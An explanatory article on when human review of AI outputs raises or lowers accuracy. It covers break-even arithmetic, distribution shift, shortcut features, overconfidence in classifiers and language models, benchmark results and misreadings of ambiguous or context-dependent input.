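# Why human review helps when AI systems meet unfamiliar cases or misread nuance

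## What human review is and when it can raise accuracy

In human review, a person examines an AI system's output, or a case the system has referred to them, and can accept, correct or reject it before it takes effect. Review matters most for inputs unlike anything in the system's training data and for inputs whose meaning depends on context the system lacks, because AI systems make more mistakes on these inputs, often without indicating uncertainty. But reviewers also let wrong answers through and change some right answers into wrong ones, so review can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

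In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used AI system that scores hospital patients for signs of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and warns staff when a score is high. COVID-19 patients had begun to arrive three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, and part of the rise may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Still, the system's behaviour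 had changed along with the patients, and it needed nurses to report the problem and a hospital to act on it.

### Where the reviewer stands

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses the broader term "human oversight". Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines this as the involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists the possible interventions as overriding, suspending or disregarding an output. A person can oversee a system before it acts, by reviewing its output, or by auditing it afterwards.

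Waymo's driverless taxis can consult a person before they act. When a car meets a confusing scene, it can send a question to a human agent, which the company compared to phoning a friend in *Fleet response* (2024). On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark, which Waymo described to California's regulator as a novel challenge for its fleet. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person for confirmation first. By the company's account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some of the late replies added to the congestion. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time, according to *Advice not control* (2026). Review before the car acts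 can prevent an error outright, but the car has to wait for the answer, and a late answer can itself disrupt traffic.

Reviewing the output is the more common arrangement, at least where AI systems make predictions for experts. For example, the system recommends a diagnosis and a doctor decides whether to accept it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call this the AI-as-advisor approach and describe it as dominant. The EDPS regards oversight at this stage as potentially the most consequential, because the person can still intervene before the output causes harm.

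An audit examines a sample of past decisions (the EDPS checklist gives 10% of the logs as an example). It is human review only in a looser sense, because it comes too late to stop those decisions from taking effect. However, an organisation can use it to measure how often the system errs and how often its reviewers notice. Without those figures, nobody knows whether reviewing the system's output helps.

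### Unfamiliar cases, unclear cases and confidence

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. For example, a speech recogniser trained on recordings of newsreaders faces distribution shift when it is used in a noisy kitchen. The shift may be in the inputs, in how common each answer is, or in the relationship between inputs and answers. An out-of-distribution case is a single input unlike those in the training data, such as a caller whose dialect never occurred in the recordings. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of COVID-19 pneumonia, which was a new class of disease for a model that had learned to recognise bacterial pneumonia.

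The loss of accuracy can be large. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that in a 2019 challenge for algorithms that classify skin lesions, the best entry's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on a familiar set of images to 58.8% on a set that better reflected the variety of clinical practice. Balanced accuracy is the average of an algorithm's accuracy on each diagnosis, so common diagnoses do not dominate the result. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly difficult.

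An ambiguous input is a different problem because it has more than one reasonable reading. For example, "I'll be there at seven" could mean morning or evening. Every word is ordinary, so knowing the language better does not help, and someone has to know the plan or ask.

A system's confidence is the probability it assigns, or states, that its answer is right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. A well-calibrated system can still be wrong often. The calibrated assistant in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a set of experiments on how people rely on AI advice, was right only 71% of the time. Good calibration helps a person see which answers to check, but calibration tends to be worse on unfamiliar cases. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that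 clinicians can recognize when their experience is inadequate and proceed cautiously, while a machine-learning system may not detect that the cases have changed and may keep making confident errors.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system gives wrong answers at a rate *e*, so its accuracy without review is 1 − *e*. A person then reviews every answer. The catch rate, *s*, is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

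After the review, a right answer has one of two histories. Either it was right and the reviewer left it right, which happens in (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) of all cases, or it was wrong and the reviewer repaired it, which happens in *e*·*s* of them. So:

accuracy after review = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*·*s*

Subtracting the original accuracy, 1 − *e*, leaves the change that the review makes:

change in accuracy = *e*·*s* − (1 − *e*)·*f*

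The first term counts repairs and the second counts damage. Review helps only if *e*·*s* exceeds (1 − *e*)·*f*, and collecting the terms in *e* turns this into a break-even point:

review helps if *e* > *f* / (*s* + *f*)

In this example with invented numbers, a reviewer corrects half of the system's wrong answers (*s* = 0.5) and changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones (*f* = 0.03). The break-even error rate is 0.03 / 0.53, or about 5.7%. The table shows this reviewer's effect on 1,000 familiar cases, where the system is wrong 5% of the time, and 1,000 unfamiliar cases, where it is wrong 40% of the time.

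| Per 1,000 cases (illustrative) | Familiar, *e* = 0.05 | Unfamiliar, *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 25 | 200 |
| Right answers spoiled | 28.5 | 18 |
| Accuracy before review | 95% | 60% |
| Accuracy after review | 94.65% | 78.2% |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns. Review raises accuracy by 18.2 percentage points on unfamiliar cases but lowers it by about a third of a point on familiar ones, where there are only 50 errors to correct and 950 right answers that the reviewer might wrongly change.

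Most organisations handle both familiar and unfamiliar cases. If this reviewer checks everything, the gains on unfamiliar cases outweigh the losses on familiar ones once unfamiliar cases make up about 1.9% of the total. Checking only the unfamiliar cases would raise accuracy further, if a person or system could identify them.

Equivalently, review raises accuracy only if *f*, the rate at which the reviewer spoils right answers, is smaller than *s* multiplied by *e* / (1 − *e*), where *s* is the rate at which he repairs wrong answers and *e* is the AI's error rate. At a 5% error rate, *f* must be less than a nineteenth of *s*. At a 40% error rate, it only has to be less than two thirds of *s*. A fairly mediocre reviewer can therefore raise accuracy on unfamiliar cases, where the AI makes more errors, while even a careful reviewer may fail to raise it on familiar ones.

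Real reviewers can do much worse than the invented one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could follow or override multi-modal AI advice (advice that draws on more than one kind of data). In one condition they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice, but also 32.2% of the correct advice. In another they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%, respectively. Even if every override of wrong advice had produced the right answer, the AI would have had to be wrong about 42% of the time in the first condition and 39% in the second for review to break even. Over the whole experiment, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so accepting all the advice would have made them at least 11 percentage points more accurate.

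How often reviewers override an AI system is, on its own, a poor guide to whether they help. Suppose a system is right two times in three and a reviewer overrides one answer in three. If the overrides all correct wrong answers, accuracy rises to 100%. If they all replace right answers, it drops to 33.3%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment with a system that was right 66.7% of the time. People adopted 81.6% of its correct recommendations and overrode a minority of the wrong ones (29.1% in one condition). Their final accuracy was 66.1%, because their corrections and new errors almost cancelled out. Override frequency alone would not have shown this.

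### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *s* and *f* as fixed, and they aren't. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, among which the researchers had planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct ratings. When a planted rating was two points off they caught 29%, and when it was four points off, 55%. (Disagreeing is also only the first half of a catch as defined here, since the reviewer still has to supply the right answer.)

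The catch rate probably also depends on the error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that errors become rarer as a system becomes more accurate, and that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. Research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, summarised in Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, suggests that organisations may also find it harder and costlier to motivate people to stay vigilant as AI systems become more reliable. Reviewers can also show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

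All of this makes the results in the familiar column worse. If the hypothetical reviewer catches only a quarter of the errors there, the break-even point rises from 5.7% to 10.7%, and accuracy after review falls to 93.4%. The unfamiliar column may also be too optimistic, because a case that is new to the system may be new to the reviewer too. But review can perform worse than assumed in that column and still help. With a catch rate of 0.3 and a false override rate of 0.1, it raises accuracy from 60% to 66%.

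Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Let *C* be the harm from leaving a wrong answer uncorrected, *D* the harm from changing a right answer to a wrong one, and *k* the burden of reviewing one case, all measured on the same scale. Review is worthwhile if *e*·*s*·*C* exceeds (1 − *e*)·*f*·*D* + *k*. In a clinic where the system's errors are mostly missed tumours and the reviewer's are mostly needless second scans, *C* might be ten times *D*. Ignoring *k*, the invented reviewer would then break even at an error rate of 0.6%, and checking the familiar cases would be well worth the small loss in accuracy.

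The time that review takes counts against it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a case in which someone checks the figures in a draft. Each lookup takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, and checking every line saves time only if the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. This is the condition above for a checker who finds every error and introduces none. A checker who finds only half of the errors would need a rate of 9%. The accompanying test used AI reviewers, so it isn't direct evidence of how people behave, but the break-even calculation is the same for both.

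So far the comparison has been with the AI system working alone. Results can also be compared with those of a person working without AI, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. In one of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People alone were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, and the AI system was right 87% of the time. A team that scored 75% there would show a large gain over people alone but a loss compared with the AI system alone. In a dataset of book reviews, people were more accurate than the AI system, at 88% against 84%.

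Berger and colleagues give a formula for a person who forms a judgement and then receives AI advice, which shows what determines *s* and *f*. They assume that the two judgements are independent and that people keep any answer on which they and the AI system agree. Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone. With two possible answers, the catch rate is *h* multiplied by the share of wrong advice that the person rejects when they disagree with it. The false override rate is (1 − *h*) multiplied by the share of correct advice that the person rejects when they disagree with it. A reviewer who knows the subject well therefore catches more errors and makes fewer false overrides than a less knowledgeable reviewer who trusts the AI system equally.

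Across the ten datasets, the AI system was right 77% of the time. When a person and the AI system disagreed and the AI system was right (21% of all cases), people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When they disagreed and it was wrong (13% of cases), people rejected its answer 80% of the time. These rounded averages suggest that people were right in roughly 69% of cases on their own and roughly 74% with advice, which is still below the AI system's 77%. The averages pool all ten datasets, and in some of them people with advice were more accurate than the AI system alone.

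Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity as a team error lower than that of either the human or the AI alone. They also list weaknesses of this standard. One can establish complementarity only once the right answers are known. The standard ignores the size of the gain and the resources used to achieve it, and a team can meet it while still performing badly, provided the human and the AI each perform worse alone.

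That last complaint may apply to the unfamiliar cases in the table. Review raised accuracy on them from 60% to 78.2%, but more than one answer in five was still wrong. If the same reviewer would have been right 85% of the time without the AI system, it would be better not to use the system on those cases. The EDPS checklist goes further and states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be in production until someone has fixed it. That seems right for a system that errs on 40% of all its cases, but less clearly right for one that errs that often on a small, recognisable fraction of them and does well on the rest.

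## How trained systems fail on cases their training did not cover

The worked example above assumed a system that errs on 5% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones. Gaps like that result from how these systems learn, and a system can have one even if it did very well in testing.

### What a low training error measures

Let *x* be an input, such as a chest X-ray, and *y* the right answer for it, such as "pneumonia". During training, an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that its answers match the known ones on as many examples as possible. Let *P*(*x*) be how often the input *x* turns up in the training data and err(*x*) how often the system gets it wrong. Training then reduces this average:

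training error = sum over all inputs of *P*(*x*) · err(*x*)

Once the system is in use, inputs turn up at different rates, *Q*(*x*). If the right answers stay the same, the error becomes:

error in use = sum over all inputs of *Q*(*x*) · err(*x*)

An input that never occurs in training adds nothing to the training error, even if the system would get it wrong every time. Rare inputs add almost nothing. If a system always fails on a kind of case that makes up one in 10,000 training examples, those failures add 0.01 percentage points to its training error. If the same kind of case makes up one in five inputs in use, they add 20 percentage points to its error rate there.

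Training examples do not determine what a system does on other inputs. Suppose there are three examples, at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, and *y* equals *x* in each. The rule *y* = *x* fits them perfectly, but so does *y* = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), because the added term is zero at all three points. At *x* = 4 the two rules give 4 and 10, and at *x* = 10 they give 10 and 514. Since the data favour neither rule, the choice depends on the training method, which may be biased towards simple curves. Whether that bias gives correct answers on new inputs depends on the real relationship between *x* and *y*.

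Developers usually test a system on examples they held back from training. This shows whether the system has merely memorised its training examples, but held-back examples from the same source have the same gaps as the rest. Systems often cope with unfamiliar inputs because the world is fairly regular, but a low error rate on familiar inputs can't confirm that unfamiliar ones follow the same pattern.

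### Three kinds of shift, and faulty inputs

There are three standard kinds of distribution shift. *P* again denotes probabilities in the training data, and *Q* denotes probabilities in use. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the answer *y* given the input *x*.

In **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not:

*Q*(*x*) ≠ *P*(*x*), while *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*)

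For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner that produces images with a different contrast. The patients have the same diseases as before, but the system was trained on few or no images like the new ones.

In **label shift**, the answers become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before:

*Q*(*y*) ≠ *P*(*y*), while *Q*(*x* | *y*) = *P*(*x* | *y*)

Suppose 90% of people with a disease and 10% of healthy people show a certain sign. If half of the people in the training data are ill, 90% of those with the sign are ill, and a system can learn to report 90% confidence that a person with the sign has the disease. A clinic then uses the system to screen the general public, of whom 1% are ill. Among 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill show the sign, and so do 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Only 9 of those 108 people, or 8.3%, are ill, but the system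 still reports 90% confidence for each of them.

In **concept shift**, the same input calls for a different answer:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *P*(*y* | *x*)

In 2019 a sudden loss of smell usually pointed to a cold or a sinus problem, but in 2020 it often pointed to COVID-19. More data from 2019 would not have helped a system learn this change, because the old examples were correct when doctors recorded them.

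A faulty input is different again, because the case itself may be perfectly ordinary. A sensor fails, someone enters centimetres in a field meant for millimetres, or a database that should supply a patient's history returns zeros. Zeros are particularly awkward because zero is often a legitimate value. A record with no previous admissions looks the same whether the patient has never been in hospital or the data feed is broken, and the system calculates an answer from it either way. (The faulty child-welfare scores discussed below are a real case.)

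### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts the answer in the training data but not once the system is in use. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to stand, and the machine prints a small mark on each image. The training data contain 1,000 portable images, 800 of which show pneumonia, and 1,000 ordinary images, 100 of which show it. A system that ignores the lungs and answers "pneumonia" only when it detects the mark is right on 1,700 of the 2,000 images, or 85%. If the visible signs in the lungs give only 80% accuracy on their own, training will favour the mark.

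Then the hospital starts using portable machines for every patient. If 100 of the next 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the same rule is right 10% of the time and raises 900 false alarms. In the notation above, this is a concept shift that affects only the mark. The relationship between lungs and pneumonia has not changed, so a system that relied on the lungs would be about as accurate as before.

The mark carried information, so using it lowered the error, which is the standard that training applies. Testing on held-back images from the same hospital would not have exposed the problem, because the mark works just as well there. To find it, someone would have had to test on images from another hospital, or know how portable machines are used and think to ask whether the system relied on the mark.

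### Why confidence stays high

One might hope that a system's confidence would at least fall on an input unlike anything in its training data. In many systems nothing makes it fall, and the simplest kind, a linear classifier, shows why. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds the results into a score, *z*. A score of zero marks the decision boundary, where the two possible answers are equally likely. The standard way to turn the score into a probability is the logistic function:

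probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the error rate. A score of 2 gives about 88% confidence, and a score of 4 gives about 98%. The score grows in proportion to the input's distance from the boundary, so confidence rises with distance.

A hypothetical classifier uses a lump's diameter to estimate whether the lump is cancerous. It was trained on lumps between 5 and 25 mm across, and it learned the score 0.4 × (diameter − 15).

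| Recorded diameter | Score | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mm | 0 | 50% |
| 20 mm | 2 | 88% |
| 25 mm | 4 | 98% |
| 60 mm | 18 | over 99.9999% |
| 0 mm | −6 | 0.25% |

No lump in the training data was close to 60 mm, yet this input receives the highest confidence in the table. It could be a kind of growth that the training data never included, or a 6.0 mm lump with a misplaced decimal point, for which the classifier would have given a 2.7% chance of cancer. The last row shows what happens if the measurement of a 20 mm lump is lost and the data feed returns zero. The classifier gives a 99.75% chance that the lump is harmless, when the correct measurement would have produced an 88% chance of cancer.

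The formula estimates *P*(*y* | *x*), the chance of each answer given the input. Whether the input is familiar depends on *P*(*x*), the probability of the input itself, which a classifier like this never estimates. Deep neural networks usually apply the same kind of formula to learned features as their final step. Their confidence doesn't necessarily rise with distance, as it does here, but the formula doesn't make it fall.

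Another way to look for doubt in a language model is to ask it the same question several times and see whether its answers vary. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that extra sampling can reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged. If a model choosing between two answers is wrong at random 30% of the time, a majority vote over five independent attempts cuts the error rate to about 16%. If the error comes from its training data, all five attempts may give the same wrong answer, which will look like certainty.

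### Heart sounds from other collections

A benchmark of heart-sound classifiers contains all three kinds of shift. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, Kutlu and Çolak (2026) trained eleven classifiers on recordings from 753 patients in a children's screening programme, then tested them without further training on two other public collections. One is a mixed set of 3,240 recordings, mostly of adults, made with different equipment in different places. The other is a curated set of 1,000 clean recordings made under one protocol, covering normal hearts and four valve diseases.

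The patients' ages and the equipment differ between the collections, which is covariate shift. Abnormal cases make up 26% of the children, 20.5% of the mixed set and 80% of the curated set, which is label shift. There is also a concept shift. The classifiers learned to detect murmurs, but in the mixed set "abnormal" means a confirmed heart diagnosis, including coronary artery disease, which often produces no murmur at all. (Kutlu and Çolak call this last change "label shift", a term that has a different meaning here.)

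The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen abnormal recording a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The nine deep-learning models scored between 0.82 and 0.90 on recordings from children they had not trained on. On the mixed set, the best model scored 0.738 and two scored close to 0.5. The table shows five of the nine models. Its last two columns give the share of abnormal and normal recordings in the curated set that each model classified correctly.

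| Model | AUROC, children | AUROC, mixed set | AUROC, curated set | Abnormal correct, curated | Normal correct, curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.806 | 47.1% | 100% |
| Hybrid-KAN | 0.900 | 0.571 | 0.909 | 0.6% | 100% |
| MaxViT | 0.865 | 0.729 | 0.821 | 99.6% | 8.0% |
| 2D-CNN | 0.830 | 0.667 | 0.255 | 100% | 0% |
| PCG-MambaConformer | 0.862 | 0.601 | 0.985 | 71.8% | 99.5% |

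The models' results on the children's recordings barely predict their other results. Hybrid-KAN and CNN-BiLSTM scored almost the same on the children's recordings, but on the curated set Hybrid-KAN classified nearly every recording as normal, while MaxViT classified nearly all of them as abnormal.

Some of these failures are easier to repair than others. Hybrid-KAN still ranked the curated recordings well, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. With the best cut-off, it would have classified 83% of the abnormal and 98% of the normal recordings correctly. Finding that cut-off, however, requires recordings from the new source with known answers. On the mixed set, even the best cut-off would have raised balanced accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points on average, so the models could not tell the two groups apart well at any cut-off.

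The effect on error rates can be worked out for CNN-BiLSTM, the best model on the children. It was wrong about 14% of them and about 28% of the mixed recordings. Calling every mixed recording normal would have been wrong only 20.5% of the time. Now add a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils a tenth of the right ones, which puts the break-even error rate at 16.7%. On the children this reviewer would lower accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, and on the mixed set the same reviewer would raise it by nearly 7. (The comparison is a little rough, because the first error rate counts patients and the second counts recordings.)

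The benchmark also includes a case where training results improved while results elsewhere got worse. In 131 of the training recordings, the annotator could not confidently rule out a murmur. When Kutlu and Çolak removed these recordings and retrained CNN-BiLSTM, its AUROC rose from 0.903 to 0.965 on the children, but fell from 0.727 to 0.662 on the mixed set and from 0.806 to 0.483 on the curated set. They suggest that the unclear recordings had made the model more robust to noise. The only other model they retrained this way also improved on the children and got worse on the other two sets.

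The study also compared four ways of measuring a model's uncertainty. The one that best identified the model's likely errors on the children showed, if anything, slightly less uncertainty on the mixed set than on the familiar recordings. Two widely used alternatives showed more: training several models and comparing their outputs, and randomly switching off parts of one model. So uncertainty measures can detect that inputs have changed, but one that works well on familiar data may not. This matters for any scheme that uses a model's confidence to choose which cases a person reviews.

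Unfamiliar cases are not always difficult, though. PCG-MambaConformer did far better on the curated set than on the children's recordings, even though the curated recordings were farther from the training data than the mixed ones on a rough map of the model's internal features. The curated classes were easy to separate, which seems to have mattered more than distance. Kutlu and Çolak acknowledge that two test collections are too few to settle the point.

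### Language models on hard and easy questions

Language models can state their confidence in words, so researchers can compare it directly with how often the models are right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study (one whose researchers publish their plan before collecting data). The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

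The average does not show the errors in both directions. The table compares logic puzzles from the LSAT (the US law-school entrance test) with reading questions from the SAT (the college entrance test).

| Model | Logic: right | Logic: confidence | Reading: right | Reading: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 88.8% | 83.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 79.4% |
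| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.4% | 71.4% | 98.8% | 82.6% |
| o3 | 96.5% | 81.5% | 97.7% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 92.7% |

GPT-4o reported more confidence on the puzzles, where it got nearly two-thirds wrong, than on the reading questions, where it got nearly all right. Seven of the eleven models got fewer than half of the puzzles right, but their average confidence ranged from 64% to 90%. The other four got at least 95% right, and o3 was underconfident even on the puzzles. These figures come from only 86 puzzles, because the researchers excluded any question to which a model had not given a usable answer.

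Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Given a person's sex and current age, a model predicts their age at death and states how likely its prediction is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the real probability. At 1 year, the hardest setting, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Between the two settings, the real probability rose by 82 percentage points but confidence rose by only 46.

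People show the same pattern, known as the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it by treating confidence as a noisy signal that responds too weakly to difficulty, which produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Across LifeEval questions, the correlation between confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94 for the five models that reason at length before answering and 0.48 for the other six. Some of the reasoning models appeared to have memorised the life tables, but the hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only the answers that showed no sign of memorisation.

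The study varies difficulty rather than distance from the training data, and the life tables are public and were probably in many models' training data. The study still supports a narrower point that matters for unfamiliar cases, which is that when a model's accuracy drops, whatever the reason, its stated confidence tends to drop by less. The models are one to two years old, and the gap between the two groups suggests that newer ones may be better calibrated.

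### How the edge of coverage moves

Which cases are unfamiliar depends on the system, and for the most capable systems this has been changing quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. People can solve all of the games, but when the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

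OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 on September 3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation used its Standard harness for this score, which suits comparisons between companies' models. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model can remember from one step to the next. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, stresses this gap and reports that the foundation revised five metrics after the launch.

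A model's apparent inability to handle new situations can therefore come partly from the set-up around it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI had already found this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed its history.

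In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but that users complained of failures in practice. If that score came from a harness that preserves reasoning, it is only a tenth of a point above September's. Smaller systems have improved on ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark in the series that uses static puzzles. In December, an open-source system with no internet access solved 91.25% of them, according to the winner's own account in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

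These results are evidence against the claim that trained systems can only repeat what their training covered, but they are weaker evidence about rare cases in everyday work. ARC Prize itself notes, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that closed games with fixed rules don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. In these games a player can try a move, see what happens and revise its idea of the rules. A radiologist's software usually has one image and one attempt, and an error may go unnoticed for months. Every ARC-AGI-3 game is also obviously new, while an unusual case in a hospital or an insurance office arrives among thousands of ordinary ones and may look just like them.

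Scores on ordinary professional tasks are lower. One test asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to OpenAI's own figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It failed at least once on each of the others, so its accuracy on a single attempt was between 62.5% and 92.5%. These failures may have nothing to do with novelty, but they show that a near-perfect score on unfamiliar games doesn't guarantee reliable office work.

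Advances in frontier models also do not improve systems already in use. The heart-sound classifier CNN-BiLSTM has about a million parameters and was trained on one collection of recordings. Performance on adults will not improve unless someone retrains or replaces it.

When an organisation replaces an AI system, the new model may handle the once unfamiliar cases as well as the familiar ones. Human review of those cases may then lower accuracy instead of raising it. The new model may also fail on other kinds of cases that nobody has yet labelled unfamiliar. An organisation that kept its old rule for which cases to review would then check answers that no longer need it and miss the new errors.

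## How systems misread ambiguous or context-dependent input

The failures described so far come from gaps in what a system has learned. A system can also misread a kind of sentence it has processed thousands of times if it lacks the fact that shows which meaning is intended. That fact may be something the writer had in mind or a habit of the writer's office.

### Where the missing context lies

The simplest case is text that can be read in more than one way. A patient sends a clinic's booking system the message "Can I move my appointment to 03/04?" An American probably means March 4, while a Briton means April 3. The system processes dates routinely, but it has no information about which format this patient uses.

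In other cases the instruction is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the system needs to know. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps, using other software) to delete the old customer files. The manager doesn't say how old, or whether to keep files that the company needs for a lawsuit. The agent has to make an assumption, and people may not notice that it was wrong until they need a deleted file.

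Tone and dialect also change what ordinary words mean. "Great, another update" is praise from one customer and a complaint from another. In Britain, "My brother's pissed again" means he is drunk, but in the United States it means he is angry. A slur can be abuse from a stranger and a joke within the group it targets. If a singer in a gay choir writes "Good luck tonight, queers" to the other singers, the message is friendly, but the same line from a stranger under the choir's photo probably isn't. A moderation filter that receives only the line can't tell the two messages apart.

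Workplaces and professions have norms that nobody states because everybody there knows them. Suppose a partner at a law firm tells an AI assistant to send the draft contract to everyone working on the deal. The other side's lawyers are working on the deal too, but any junior at the firm would know not to send them a draft with the client's private comments in the margin. The instruction looks complete, so the assistant has no obvious reason to ask who should receive it.

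### What more training cannot fix

Suppose 70% of the clinic's patients write the day first and 30% write the month first. The best possible system that has only the text "03/04" will always answer April 3, and it will be wrong 30% of the time:

lowest error from the text alone = 1 − *P*(likeliest reading | text)

Another million messages would help the system estimate more precisely what share of patients mean April 3, but it would still be wrong 30% of the time. Choosing each reading as often as patients mean it would raise the error to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. Better calibration would not help either, since the system's 70% confidence in April 3 already matches the share of patients who mean that date.

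Context can lower the error. Suppose the system also knows whether the patient's phone is set to American English. Out of 100 such messages, 27 of the 30 month-first writers have that setting, and so do 7 of the 70 day-first writers. The system now answers March 4 for the 34 patients with the setting, which is wrong for 7 of them, and April 3 for the other 66, which is wrong for 3. The error drops to 10%. If *z* stands for the added context, the general formula is:

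lowest error with context = 1 − sum over all *z* of *P*(*z* | text) · *P*(likeliest reading | text, *z*)

The error with context is never higher than the error from the text alone, but it is lower only if the context sometimes changes which reading is most likely. Suppose the odds favored April 3 by 60/40 for younger patients and 80/20 for older ones. April 3 would still be the best guess for everyone, so knowing a patient's age would not prevent any errors. Asking "Do you mean April 3?" would prevent all of them, provided the patient reads the question properly.

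The same limit applies to a human reviewer who has only the text. She can't tell which answers are wrong, so if she overrides a share *q* of all answers, her catch rate and her false override rate both equal *q*. Accuracy changes by 0.3*q* − 0.7*q*, or −0.4*q*. Overriding one answer in ten would lower accuracy by 4 percentage points, however carefully she reads. A receptionist who can phone the patient has a catch rate near 1 and a false override rate near 0, and raises accuracy by almost 30 points.

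### How a majority vote removes a reading

Developers often train text classifiers on labels that people have assigned. When the labellers disagree, developers commonly keep the majority's answer and discard the rest.

Suppose 70% of readers take a certain kind of comment as sarcastic and 30% take it as sincere. If three randomly chosen readers label each comment and the majority decides, the label will be "sincere" 21.6% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). With five labellers this falls to 16.3%, and with a hundred or so it almost never happens. A system that fits these labels will learn about 78%, 84% or nearly 100% confidence in "sarcastic", although only 70% of readers take the comments that way. Adding labellers, which normally makes a dataset more reliable, therefore makes this system more overconfident.

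Majority voting loses more when the minority is right. Suppose one labeller in ten knows how the choir uses the word "queers" and marks its messages as friendly, while the other nine mark them as abuse. With three labellers per message, 27.1% of the messages get at least one "friendly" label, but only 2.8% get a majority. A filter trained on the results will block nearly all the choir's messages. If the test labels come from the same kind of vote, the filter will also score well for blocking them.

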